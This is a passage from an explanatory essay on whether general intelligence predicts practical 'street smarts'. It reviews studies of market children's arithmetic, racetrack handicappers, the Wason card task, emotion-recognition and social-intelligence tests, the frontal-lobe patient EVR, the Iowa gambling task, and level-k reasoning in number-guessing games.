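| First round: written division | 15% | 56% |
| Later round: sale (real or pretend) | 85% | 10% |
| Later round: spoken subtraction and division | 45% | 59% |
| Later round: market word problem, first try | 36% | 1% |

In the word problem, a boy goes to a market with 200 rupees, where a kilogram of peas costs 100 rupees and a kilogram of tomatoes costs 90. He buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes. The children had to work out, without paper, how much he has left (137 rupees). Almost none of the schoolchildren managed it, although the format should have been familiar from class. Many of them had slow methods. Given 24 × 8 on paper, some wrote out eight 24s and added them, which is very hard to do without paper.

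Banerjee and colleagues tested several other explanations. Encouraging the working children and giving them market problems first tended to lower their stress but did not improve their school arithmetic. Paying for correct answers made no detectable difference to either group. Hints on method did not help either group more than a second attempt alone did.

These results do not show that changing the wording of a problem is enough to destroy a skill. When the researchers gave children the same additions and multiplications aloud, with and without a concrete context, the differences were small. Working children got 72% right with the context and 64% without it, and schoolchildren got 73% and 78%. The much larger gaps in the table also reflect the number of steps, the use of paper and the methods each group knew. Children were not randomly assigned to school or work, and the groups differed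 in other ways too. In the first round, the schoolchildren were on average a full grade ahead.

The best evidence on whether school learning carries over comes from comparing working children who were still in school with those who had left. Those still enrolled did almost twice as well on abstract problems, but no better on the market word problem. The skills they had evidently gained at school did not help them with selling vegetables.

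Thorndike and Woodworth's theory fits these results fairly well, if its "elements" are taken to be methods. As in the experiments on areas, the working children's skill declined as the problems became less like the ones they were used to. In Delhi, 96% could work out the total for an imaginary sale of their own goods at the usual price, and 88% could do so at a new price. The figure fell to 69% when a second item was added, and to 61% with two goods sold in unfamiliar units, although these problems were also harder.

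### IQ at the racetrack

The market studies did not measure IQ, so they can't show whether brighter children were the better traders. In *A Day at the Races* (1986), Ceci and Liker measured the IQ of 30 men who regularly went to the races, and tested how well they could use horses' past performances to predict which horse would have the shortest odds when the race began. At an American track those odds depend on how much the crowd bets on each horse, so the men were partly predicting other people's bets. Ceci and Liker classed the 14 men who predicted very accurately as experts and the other 16 as non-experts.

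They then had the men compare pairs of horses, and used the answers to work out how each man weighed the facts. The experts judged facts in combination. A fast finish, for example, counted for more or less depending on the quality of the other horses and the state of the track. The complexity of an expert's reasoning was unrelated to his IQ. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, give average IQs of 100.8 for the experts and 99.3 for the non-experts, both close to the population mean.

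Douglas Detterman and Spry reanalysed Ceci and Liker's data in 1988. Among the experts, IQ correlated at 0.35 with success in picking the top horse, or 0.59 after correction for unreliability. Among the non-experts, the correlation was -0.25, or -0.42 after correction. IQ and skill may therefore be linked among the experts. Ceci and Liker had selected the experts for being nearly always right, so their success rates could hardly differ, and this restricted range may have hidden part of the link.

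But neither side had enough data. With 14 experts, an observed correlation of 0.35 is compatible with true values from about -0.2 to 0.7, and with 16 non-experts, -0.25 is compatible with values from about -0.7 to 0.3. Even the similar average IQs are weak evidence, because if IQs varied in these groups as they do in the population, the margin of error on the 1.5-point difference would be about 11 points either way.

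The men Ceci and Liker studied were also a selected group. The University of Eastern Finland's *Men from Finland with higher IQ more likely to bet* reports that, among more than 15,000 Finnish men, those with higher IQs were more likely to bet on horses, spent more and chose more complex bets. This shows that regular bettors can differ from the public in IQ, though the study does not cover who wins. The safest conclusion from Ceci and Liker's study is that men of average IQ, and some well below it, can learn to reason about a familiar subject in very complicated ways.

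However, *A day at the stock market* (Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn) reports that such knowledge does not carry over to unfamiliar situations until someone points out the similarities. A buyer negotiating with a seller has nobody to do this. The finding matches common advice on teaching for transfer. *How to Promote Transfer of Learning* (Sieck, 2021) recommends practising a skill in varied conditions and comparing problems that look different but have the same kind of solution.

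### Wason's cards and the detection of cheats

One laboratory puzzle is more relevant to street smarts, because people solve it much better when it is about catching rule-breakers. The psychologist Peter Wason devised the original version in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

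The answer is A and 7, but most people choose A alone, or A and 4, and usually no more than about 10% get it right. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a version about a police officer checking drinkers in a bar. Each card gives a person's drink on one side and their age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. About three quarters of the students solved it, even though the two puzzles have the same structure.

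| Letters and numbers | Drinks and ages | Turn over? |
|---|---|---|
| A: an odd number on the back would break the rule | Beer: the drinker might be too young | Yes |
| K: the rule covers only vowels | Coke: anyone may drink it | No |
| 4: either kind of letter is allowed | Aged 22: may drink either | No |
| 7: a vowel on the back would break the rule | Aged 16: might be drinking beer | Yes |

If people solved the bar version with a general skill in logic, they should be able to solve the letter version too. Studying logic doesn't help much either. In 1986 Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak and colleagues gave university students problems of this kind before and after a full introductory logic course, and the students improved by only about 3 percentage points. On Barnett and Ceci's scheme, these problems are much closer to a logic course than buying a car is.

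The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed that natural selection gave humans a mental mechanism specifically for detecting cheats, because people who exchange favours need to notice those who take a benefit without giving anything in return. To rule out familiarity with the rules as an explanation, Cosmides (1989) invented strange ones, such as that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. About three quarters of participants chose correctly when the accompanying story made cassava a privilege that men had to earn. Far fewer did when the story presented the rule as a description of local habits.

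Cosmides then reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root." Logically, only a tattooed man who doesn't eat cassava breaks this rule. But most participants still chose to check the cassava eaters and the men without tattoos. They were looking for people who had taken something they weren't entitled to, which led them to the logically wrong answer. This is good evidence that people do not solve such puzzles by formal logic, though it does not show that they have a faculty devoted to detecting cheats.

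According to one rival account, people are good in general at deontic reasoning, or reasoning about what someone may or must do. Cheng and Holyoak argued in 1985 that people learn general rules about permission from everyday life, such as that someone must meet a precondition before taking an action. Ken Manktelow and David Over found that people also reason well about precautions, such as the rule that anyone who clears up spilt blood must wear rubber gloves. Someone who breaks this rule takes a risk but doesn't cheat anybody. Cosmides and Tooby replied that people have a separate faculty for managing hazards. They and their colleagues supported this with a patient with brain damage who reasoned normally about precautions but much worse about social exchange. This is hard to explain if one general ability handles both, but the evidence comes from a single patient.

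Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto proposed in 1995 that people choose whichever cards the wording and story make seem relevant. On this view, a story about under-age drinkers draws attention to the 16-year-old. The researchers wrote versions that made the counterexample just as obvious without involving cheats, permissions or duties. More than half of participants solved some of these versions, which a mental faculty for detecting cheats cannot explain.

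The task also differs between the versions. In the letter version people have to check whether the rule is true, while in the bar version the rule is in force and they have to find who has broken it. Part of the difference in success may therefore have nothing to do with detecting cheats. Relevance and deontic reasoning together explain more of the results than a special ability to detect cheats does, although they don't easily account for the patient.

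Whichever account is right, high cognitive ability is less of an advantage in the social versions. Keith Stanovich and Richard West (1998) compared American students' scores on the SAT, which correlates highly with g. For a rule about destinations and means of travel, which involved no duty or permission, about 8% of students chose correctly, and they averaged about 80 points more on the SAT than the rest. The gap was about 35 points for the drinking rule and about 10 for a rule requiring a store manager's approval for large purchases.

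The size of a gap between groups depends partly on how many people succeed, but that explains little of the difference here. If success reflects an underlying skill that is normally distributed, the three gaps correspond to correlations of roughly 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05. The first is the least certain, because only 17 students solved that problem. Stanovich and West's explanation is that most people's quick response to a rule about duties happens to be correct, while on other rules the quick response is wrong and people have to reason deliberately to override it.

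More able people were no worse at catching rule-breakers, but their ability helped them less. The task is also easier than judging a car seller, because participants are told the rule and the information on the cards is true, whereas a seller can lie about the gearbox.

### Learning quickly and carrying over little

People with high g can learn each new field faster and still carry little over from one field to the next. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald put the correlation between cognitive ability and performance in job training at about 0.50. That average may rest on generous corrections of the kind Sackett and colleagues criticised, but even a much lower correlation would mean a substantial advantage. Ability can also continue to help after training. In a study of pianists that Hambrick and colleagues describe, practice accounted for 45% of the variance in sight-reading, and working memory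 accounted for another 7.4%. Working memory helped about as much at every level of practice.

A simple model shows how someone can learn quickly yet transfer little skill to a new field. Suppose that after t hours of practice a learner has reached 1 − e^(−kt) of the highest possible skill, where k is 0.02 for a fast learner and 0.01 for a slow one. After 100 hours each, the fast learner is at 86% and the slow one at 63%. If no skill carries over when they take up a new field, both start again from zero. The fast learner will soon be ahead, but needs 50 hours to reach the level of a slow learner with 100 hours of practice in that field.

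In this model, IQ would correlate with skill among people with equal practice, even though no skill carries over from one setting to another. So if cleverer people are better negotiators, they may simply have learned more from the same experience of negotiating.

A fast learner also needs feedback. Thorndike and Woodworth's participants found out the true area after every guess, and a customer is likely to correct a child who charges the wrong price for onions. But if the car buyer pays £5,700, she will probably think she did well to stay under her limit, because the seller has no reason to tell her that he would have taken £5,200.

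## Reading people

The buyer may never learn what the seller would have accepted, but she can watch his face and listen to his voice while they talk. Since the 1920s, psychologists have tried to test how well people read such cues, at first as part of a broader "social intelligence".

In 1920, two decades after his experiments on transfer, Edward Thorndike defined social intelligence as the ability to understand and manage other people and to act wisely in dealing with them. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test followed in 1926. A later version asked people to solve a social problem, remember names and faces, name the mental state behind a remark and choose the best ending for a joke. Weis and Süß (2005) report in *Social Intelligence* that scores on the test correlated at up to 0.70 with verbal intelligence but did not agree with other measures of social intelligence. Landy, in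 *History, Her Story*, describes the research from 1920 to the early 1960s as a "largely mindless empirical search" for anything that correlated with the 1926 test. In 1978 Daniel Keating compared three written tests of social skill with three academic tests. The social tests correlated no more closely with each other than with the academic ones, and they predicted peers' ratings of how well people got on socially no better than the academic tests did.

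Social skill looked more distinct from academic intelligence when researchers watched people interact. In 1983, Martin Ford and Marie Tisak rated how people behaved in an interview, and the ratings grouped with other measures of social skill rather than with academic ability. A year later, Norman Frederiksen and colleagues had people play a doctor interviewing a patient. Few measures of their performance correlated substantially with academic intelligence, and some of those correlations were negative. A few negative correlations among many are weak evidence that clever people are worse with patients. But the contrast with earlier written tests suggests that much of those tests' overlap with IQ came from the written format, which gave good readers an advantage.

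### Who decides what a face expresses

Since 1990, much of the research has been about emotional intelligence. Some questionnaires ask people to rate themselves on items such as "I am sensitive to the feelings and emotions of others", which Emotion Researcher's *Emotional Intelligence* quotes as typical. An insensitive person can easily agree with that item. Tests of ability emotional intelligence, which is skill at perceiving, understanding and managing emotions, instead set tasks and score the answers.

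The best-known test of emotional intelligence is the Mayer–Salovey–Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). *Putting 'Emotional Intelligences' in Their Place* lists its four parts: perceiving emotions, using them to aid performance, understanding how they arise and develop, and managing them in oneself and others. In the part on understanding, test-takers might read about a man who is short of money and has just heard that the buyer for his car isn't coming, then say what he is most likely to feel.

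Other tests cover only emotion recognition, or how accurately someone can tell what people feel from their face, voice and body. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (Eyes Test), people see a photograph cropped to the area around the eyes and pick which of four words best describes what the person pictured thinks or feels. *Cognitive and affective Theory of Mind in adolescence* gives the example of "irritated", "sarcastic", "worried" and "friendly".

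The photographs in the Eyes Test came from magazines, and nobody had recorded what the people in them were feeling, so it is hard to say what makes a word the correct answer. Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues, who devised the test, chose the target words themselves and kept the pictures on which enough judges agreed with their choices.

The MSCEIT also relied on agreement. In one method of scoring, an answer earned a mark equal to the share of a large reference group that had chosen it. If 60% of the group thought the man without a buyer would feel anxious and 10% thought he would feel ashamed, someone who answered "anxious" would get 0.6 and someone who answered "ashamed" would get 0.1. This is reasonable for easy questions, but if shame were the right answer, the few who saw it would lose marks, as they would on the tacit-knowledge tests. Such a test can't identify people who notice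 much more than others do, which is what people usually mean by street-smart. Using experts' answers instead helps only if the experts are better at reading emotions.

Some tests have more objective answers. In one that Sternberg's group used, each photograph showed two people who were either a couple or strangers. Other tests use actors, and the correct answer is the emotion the actor was trying to show. But an actor wants the audience to recognise the emotion, while someone selling a car may be trying to hide what he feels.

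### How much emotional intelligence overlaps with g

In *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014) proposed adding emotional intelligence to John Carroll's list of broad abilities beneath g, at the same level as fluid reasoning. They used the MSCEIT and compared several statistical models, including one in which a single factor explained all the scores and others in which the emotional tasks also had their own factor.

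Much of the earlier research had used the same test, the MSCEIT, so the emotional factor could have reflected peculiarities of that test. *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) therefore repeated the analysis with different tests and data from 830 people. The results also supported a hierarchy in which emotional intelligence is a broad ability made up of narrower ones.

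This is better evidence for a distinct ability than Sternberg's group produced for practical intelligence. But an ability beneath g in the hierarchy still correlates with g. According to *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025), theory predicts that emotional intelligence will correlate at about 0.60 with other broad abilities, after adjustment for unreliability.

Test scores themselves are less closely related. *Enhancing the Prediction of Emotionally Intelligent Behavior* (2018) found a correlation of 0.35 between verbal reasoning and ability emotional intelligence. In 2004 David Van Rooy and Chockalingam Viswesvaran put the average correlation between emotional intelligence and general mental ability at 0.22, though they included questionnaires in which people rated themselves. The figure of 0.60 is higher mainly because it comes from a statistical model that estimates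 how closely the underlying abilities are related, after removing measurement error and anything peculiar to a single task.

### Emotion recognition and the Eyes Test

The car buyer mostly needs to recognise emotions, and there is much more data on this skill. *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity* (Murphy and Hall, 2010) pooled 38 samples with 2,988 people who had judged strangers' feelings, intentions or traits from photographs, recordings or video. Accuracy correlated with intelligence at 0.19 (margin of error 0.16 to 0.23). *A meta-analysis of the relationship between emotion recognition ability and intelligence* (2019) covered 133 samples and also found a correlation of 0.19.

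The two analyses differ on whether richer material strengthens the link with intelligence. The 2019 one found higher correlations for tests that combine face, voice and body than for tests with still pictures. Murphy and Hall found a correlation of 0.27 for voices alone and 0.18 for sound with video. They suspect that the lower figure is due to one widely used test, in which people interpret short clips of a single woman. Its average correlation with intelligence was 0.10, against 0.21 for the other tests. This explanation seems likely, so their figures don't give us reason to think that IQ matters less when people can see as well as hear.

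Baron-Cohen's group had thought that the Eyes Test was independent of general intelligence, because people seem to judge eyes quickly and automatically. Baker, Peterson and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Eyes and IQ*. Using 77 correlations from 3,583 people, they found an average correlation of 0.24 between intelligence and Eyes Test scores. Verbal ability was no more closely related to the scores than non-verbal ability.

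The average correlation was 0.15 for the Wechsler tests, which are among the most widely used IQ tests, and 0.32 for the others. Baker and colleagues could not explain the difference. More of the Wechsler samples (69% against 37%) included people with conditions such as autism or schizophrenia, but the correlation did not differ significantly between clinical and other samples.

The Eyes Test may also partly measure vocabulary, because it requires people to know the exact meaning of words for states of mind, including some uncommon ones. Peterson and Miller (2012), in *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences*, gave it to 42 college students and found that verbal IQ helped to predict their scores but a test of memory for faces did not. The sample was small, and the later meta-analysis found no verbal advantage, which counts against a purely verbal explanation. But Olderbak, Wilhelm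 and colleagues (2015), in *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, also found that a short version was strongly related to vocabulary and only moderately to other measures of emotion perception.

If vocabulary raises the scores, 0.24 overstates how much IQ helps with reading eyes. But the test is not very reliable, which lowers its correlations. *Cognitive and affective Theory of Mind in adolescence* cites studies in which people took the test twice, and the correlations between their two scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.83. With the lowest of these figures and a reliability of 0.9 for the IQ test, the standard correction raises 0.24 to about 0.32. Nobody knows which of the two effects is larger.

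The correlations also do not explain why brighter people do somewhat better. Murphy and Hall suggest that both kinds of test reward attention, or that intelligent people choose better test-taking strategies. They also suggest that more intelligent people learn more about what expressions mean from the same daily experience, which would fit their advantage in job training.

### Judging a stranger's character

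The buyer also needs to know what the seller is like when he isn't selling a car, because an honest man may be nervous about haggling and a dishonest one may be relaxed. Since at least the 1930s, psychologists have asked whether some people are "good judges" of personality in general. In a typical study, participants watch strangers on video and rate a trait such as assertiveness. Researchers then compare the ratings with the strangers' self-descriptions, their behaviour, or the opinions of people who know them.

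In 1955 Lee Cronbach showed that simple ways of scoring these comparisons mix several skills. In the invented example below, two judges rate how anxious three sellers are, from 1 to 10.

| | Seller's own account | Dee | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seller | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Second seller | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Third seller | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Total of squared gaps | | 8 | 27 |

Dee is the better judge by the total of squared gaps, although she gave everyone the same rating. Eve overestimates everyone's anxiety, but she ranked the three sellers in the right order. If the buyer wanted to know which seller was most likely to drop his price, she should ask Eve.

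Judges can also score well by knowing what people are usually like. Most people describe themselves as more polite than cruel, so a judge who rates a stranger that way will generally be right without looking at him. To measure how well the judge sees what sets the stranger apart, researchers can subtract the average person's profile before scoring. A buyer needs this kind of accuracy when a seller may be unusually dishonest.

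The link with intelligence is again modest. In 1997, Mark Davis and Linda Kraus combined 21 results and found an average correlation of 0.23 between intellectual ability and accuracy in judging other people, including things other than personality. Only one of the studies Murphy and Hall collected was purely about personality. In that study, Richard Lippa and Joshua Dietz tested 109 people and found that IQ correlated at 0.24 with overall accuracy and at 0.34 with accuracy in judging extraversion. With so few people, the true overall correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.4. In another study Murphy and Hall collected, intelligence correlated at 0.31 with accuracy in rating other people's performance at work.

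It is unclear whether some people are good at judging others in general. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* (2025) lists as an open question whether someone who judges one kind of characteristic accurately also judges other kinds accurately. Someone who is good at spotting extraverts might be poor at spotting cheats.

People still feel able to judge strangers. According to *Accuracy in Judging Others’ Personalities*, they form fairly stable impressions of how trustworthy or competent somebody is after seeing a picture for a tenth of a second. A stable impression can easily be wrong, and a seller who looks trustworthy benefits whether or not he is honest.

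### The patient who kept his IQ

The correlations suggest that IQ and social judgement are weakly related. Some patients with brain damage seem to show that a person can even keep one and lose the other completely. The best-known case is EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985.

EVR was a successful accountant with a reputation for prudence. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumour that had been pressing on both frontal lobes. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) reports that he went back to work after three months, then left to start a building business with a former colleague whom their employer had fired, and lost all his savings. Several employers dismissed him for being late and disorganised. His wife left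 him, and a second marriage also ended in divorce. He later hoped to marry a socialite 14 years older than him, and tried to persuade her to back a business driving rich people around the country in a motor home.

Two years after the operation, his verbal IQ was 120, higher than that of about 91% of people, and his non-verbal IQ was 108. He did well on tests of memory and on a card-sorting test that neurologists use to detect frontal lobe damage. One assessment concluded that his problems were emotional and that psychotherapy could help.

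He could also reason about other people's dilemmas. One test question described a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient after learning that the patient had resorted to cannibalism to survive. EVR answered sensibly that a psychiatrist's duty is to treat patients, not judge them. Loring and Meador consider this contrast between good answers and bad decisions the most valuable part of the case. The contrast is also a reason to be wary of written tests of social judgement, such as the situational judgement tests employers use, because EVR might have passed them.

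But EVR had become bad at making decisions in general, not just decisions about people, and the disastrous partnerships were the most expensive examples. He could spend a whole day washing his hair and shaving, and he compared brands and prices at length before buying anything small. He kept dead houseplants and five broken television sets.

Studies of larger groups support this broader description. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, cite an experiment in which patients with damage in this area had to say how they would deal with an angry friend at a party, or with a restaurant bill when they had no money. They came up with fewer workable solutions to both the social and the non-social problems than other people did. So EVR's good answers are not typical of everyone with such damage.

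Age at the time of injury may matter. Loring and Meador describe two people whose frontal lobes were damaged before they were 16 months old. As adults they stole, lied and neglected their children, and unlike EVR, they couldn't give the socially appropriate answer when asked. A likely reason is that EVR had learned the rules before his operation and could still recite them, while the other two had never learned them.

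### Gut feelings and the Iowa gambling task

Damasio explains cases like EVR's with the somatic-marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, such as by sweating or a faster heartbeat, and the brain links this reaction to the kind of situation that caused it. When a similar choice comes up, part of the reaction returns as a gut feeling, which steers the person away from the bad option before they have finished weighing it up. Damasio proposed that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is needed to bring the reaction back. On this account, EVR could list the objections to a partner whose last employer had fired him, but had no gut feeling against the partnership.

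Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues devised the Iowa gambling task in 1994 to test such patients. Players choose cards from four decks. In two decks, every card pays $100, but occasional fines add up to $1,250 for every ten cards, so players lose $250 over those ten cards. In the other two, every card pays $50, but the fines come to $250 over the same number, so players gain $250. Nobody tells the players this, and it is hard to keep a running total for each deck.

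Healthy players gradually move to the two good decks. They also begin to sweat slightly just before they pick from a bad deck, which can be measured because sweat makes skin conduct electricity better. Patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the bad decks and don't show this reaction beforehand. In 1997 Bechara and colleagues reported that healthy players were already sweating and choosing well when they couldn't yet explain which decks were bad, which suggested that the bodily reaction came before conscious knowledge.

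Critics have questioned each step. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well usually already knew which decks were better, so conscious knowledge could explain their choices without any help from the body. The sweating may not be a warning either, because the bad decks also have larger wins and losses. When Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the decks so that the good ones had the larger amounts, players sweated more before choosing from those.

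The patients' poor results may also have a simpler cause. The bad decks start with a run of wins, so players first learn to like them and then have to change their minds. Schneider and Koenigs report that patients with this damage have trouble whenever a choice that used to be rewarding turns bad. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the losses appeared early, and the patients then did about as well as healthy people. Damage to other parts of the frontal lobes can lower scores too, though a study of 344 patients found that low scores were most strongly associated with ventromedial damage.

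The task is therefore useful for detecting problems with learning from gains and losses, but it is weaker evidence that gut feelings guide good decisions. It also doesn't test street smarts, because the decks follow a fixed order and no opponent gains when the player loses. A seller, by contrast, can notice that a buyer is becoming suspicious and offer her tea to put her at ease.

### What brain damage cannot show about healthy people

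EVR's case shows that the brain needs some region for everyday decisions that it doesn't need for most IQ questions. The case is sometimes taken as proof that intelligence and good judgement are independent, but it doesn't settle whether the two go together among healthy people. For comparison, careful car owners look after both the engine and the brakes, so across a thousand used cars the condition of one will predict the condition of the other. Cutting one car's brake line leaves its engine running perfectly but hardly changes that correlation.

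Similarly, IQ and judgement might go together in healthy people because both benefit from good health and a good upbringing, or because people with high g learn more from experience. An injury can impair judgement and spare IQ in one person without showing that the two were unrelated before. EVR was both bright and prudent before the tumour.

Outcomes in single cases also depend on the details of the damage. Loring and Meador contrast EVR with K.M., who had become violent and reckless after a skull fracture at 16 and had severe epilepsy. The surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of K.M.'s frontal lobes. K.M.'s IQ score rose from 83 to 94, possibly because he took a different form of the test, and his behaviour improved so much that six years later he was one of the more popular people in his village. He probably improved because the diseased tissue had been disrupting the healthy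 tissue around it.

### How much a higher IQ helps with the seller

This research is mainly relevant to reading the seller, one of the six tasks in the car purchase. The correlation between IQ and accuracy is about 0.2, or perhaps 0.3 if the tests were more reliable. If two buyers are picked at random, the one with the higher IQ will therefore read the seller better 56 to 60% of the time. This contradicts the belief that clever people are worse at reading others.

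These figures come mostly from actors who wanted to be understood and strangers who had nothing to gain from the judge's mistakes. Someone hiding anxiety or pretending to be annoyed by a low offer is harder to read, and IQ may not help as much.

The patients are more relevant to the last task, sticking to a limit. EVR could probably have explained why a buyer who sets a limit of £5,800 shouldn't pay £6,200, and then paid it anyway. His case shows that knowing the right answer is sometimes not enough, but it doesn't show how often healthy people with high IQs have the same trouble.

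## Reasoning against an opponent

A buyer who reads the seller's mood correctly still has to predict what he will do next, which is the third of her six tasks. His next move depends partly on what he expects her to do, and he may know that she is trying to predict him too. Economists study this kind of reasoning with games played for money, where they can measure exactly how well each player anticipated the others.

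### Guessing two thirds of the average

Suppose many people each write down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is two thirds of 33, or 22. Another step gives 15, the next gives 10, and the numbers keep falling towards 0. If everybody picks 0, nobody can do better by changing only their own number. Economists call such a set of choices a Nash equilibrium.

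The level-k model describes how far people follow this chain of reasoning. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. In experiments by Rosemarie Nagel and others in the 1990s, guesses clustered around the numbers that level-1 and level-2 players would choose.

Guessing the equilibrium, 0, usually loses the game, even though it would be the right answer in an exam. If people in the room guess at random, the target is about 33. Every guess from 1 to 66 is closer to that than 0 is, so about two thirds of the room beats the person who solved the game. The winner is whoever best predicts how far the others will think. A player's level therefore reflects what she believes about her opponents as well as how far she can reason. Someone who knows that the equilibrium is 0 may still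 write 22, because she expects most people to stop at 33.

In 1998, Teck-Hua Ho, Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt compared the game to selling shares before a crash. Investors want to sell slightly earlier than everyone else, but those who sell far too early miss most of the rise.

The model also fits some behaviour outside the laboratory. Film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, and Brown and colleagues reported in 2012 that such films earn more. This makes sense if many cinema-goers don't ask why the studio kept the film from critics, since those who did would suspect that it was bad. A car seller who doesn't mention a faulty gearbox can profit in the same way.

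### Ability and learning in the guessing game

In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2016) tested whether people who reason well about abstract patterns are better at this game. They gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a 30-minute Raven test, in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern. They divided the students in each session into a top and bottom half by score and put them in groups of three.

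Each group played ten rounds, and in each round the player whose number was closest to 70% of the group's average won $6. After every round the players saw all three numbers and the target, and they knew which half each opponent came from. The equilibrium is again 0, but a player who chose 0 against guesses of 30 and 50 would lose to the player who chose 30, because the target would be about 19.

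In the first round, ability made no detectable difference. High scorers chose 42.9 on average and low scorers 43.6, both well above the 35 that one step of reasoning gives. Over all ten rounds, though, high scorers earned $3.56 more than low scorers in groups that mixed the two. The average player earned $20, so high scorers made about $21.80 and low scorers about $18.20, or 36% and 30% of the prize money in a typical round, compared with the 33% each player would get by luck. The high scorers' lead grew from 27 cents a round in the first five rounds to 44 cents in the last five, and reached 79 cents in the final round.

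In the mixed groups, the average choices of high and low scorers differed by only 0.4, so high scorers did not get this lead by choosing lower numbers. To find out what they did differently, Gill and Prowse fitted a level-k model in which a level-0 player copies the group's last average, a level-1 player chooses 70% of it and a level-2 player chooses 49%. After an average of 40, for example, these players would choose 40, 28 and 20. According to the model, about 60% of the high scorers in mixed groups moved up a level during the game, but only 28% of the low scorers did.

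This difference may not be entirely due to ability. In groups of only low scorers, 66% moved up a level, so they were evidently able to learn. Gill and Prowse suggest that low scorers in mixed groups may have lost motivation because the high scorers were earning more.

High scorers also adjusted to their opponents, which is closer to what people mean by street smarts.

| Average level | Among their own half | In mixed groups |
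|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 1.97 | 1.76 |
| Low scorers | 1.63 | 1.52 |

High scorers reasoned further when all their opponents were high scorers too. Low scorers did not, and the small drop in their average could be chance. By not adjusting, they earned about $2 less than the most they could have. But the experimenters had told everyone how able their opponents were, and a car buyer has to judge that for herself.

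Even the high scorers didn't think far enough ahead. The most profitable levels of reasoning were 3 and 4, even against weak opponents, because the numbers fell from round to round. In the mixed groups, high scorers earned about $4.60 less than the best type of player would have earned, and low scorers $7.75 less.

Gill and Prowse also gave personality questionnaires to 270 of the students, and those who were more agreeable and emotionally stable earned more. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on this combination of traits earned, on average, 13 cents more a round. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on reasoning earned 11 cents more, though this second estimate is imprecise. Agreeable people may earn more because they are better at imagining what others are thinking.

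Some other experiments have found that ability matters from the start. Burnham and colleagues reported in 2009 that people with higher cognitive ability chose lower numbers in a single-round guessing game. That suggests they reasoned further, but a lower number wins only if the other players have also reasoned far enough.

### Whether a player's level carries over to other games

If strategic skill is general, someone who thinks two steps ahead in one game should do so in the next, or at least still think further ahead than the same people. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2014) tested this with 116 students at Ohio State University. The students played ten two-person games of two kinds and learned no results until the end.

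Four of the games were "undercutting games". In one of these, both players choose a whole number from 1 to 7. If the other player chooses 2, 3 or 4, a player wins $10 from them by choosing exactly one less. If the other chooses 5 or more, the winning choice is 4. A level-1 player chooses 4, a level-2 player 3 and a level-3 player 2, while in equilibrium both players choose 1.

The other six were guessing games in which each player had a different range and target. For example, one player chooses a number between 100 and 500 and tries to hit 0.7 times her opponent's number, while he chooses between 300 and 900 and tries to hit 1.3 times hers. At level 1, she expects him to choose the middle of his range, 600, so she chooses 420. At level 2, she expects him to assume she will choose the middle of her range, 300, and so to choose 390, so she chooses 273.

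| Games compared | Students at the same level in both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games with all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

A student's level in one undercutting game therefore predicted their level in another fairly well, but it did not predict how they would play the guessing games. The students' ranking didn't carry over either. If two students were picked at random, the one who ranked higher in the undercutting games also ranked higher in the guessing games 22.7% of the time, and lower 25.0% of the time. The remaining pairs tied in at least one kind of game. The pattern resembles the earlier findings on near and far transfer, except that here even the far case involved two number games played against one opponent in the same room on the same day.

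The students also took several short tests before playing. A ten-question IQ quiz did not predict their level in either kind of game. Their total score on all the tests correlated at 0.17 with how much their choices would earn on average against everyone else's. With 116 students, the true correlation could be from about zero to 0.34, which is consistent with the modest correlations found for reading people. The Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions on which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong, was the only individual test that clearly predicted these earnings.

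Players who reasoned at a higher level did not always earn more money. Level-2 players earned the most, because most of their opponents were at level 1. Georganas and colleagues also had each student make separate choices against a random opponent, the opponent with the highest test scores and the one with the lowest. Some students reasoned further against the highest-scoring opponent, but those who played the equilibrium in the undercutting games were the least likely to change their choice. Georganas and colleagues suspect that many of these were "stubborn Nash" players, who play the equilibrium whoever they are facing. In these experiments, they come closest to the clever person who solves the problem and ignores the opponent, but their IQ scores did not differ clearly from other students'.

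These results are strong evidence that a person's level in one kind of game need not predict their play in another, but weaker evidence against a general skill at outthinking opponents. An unstable level can be a sign of skill, because a skilled player should change level when she expects opponents to think differently.

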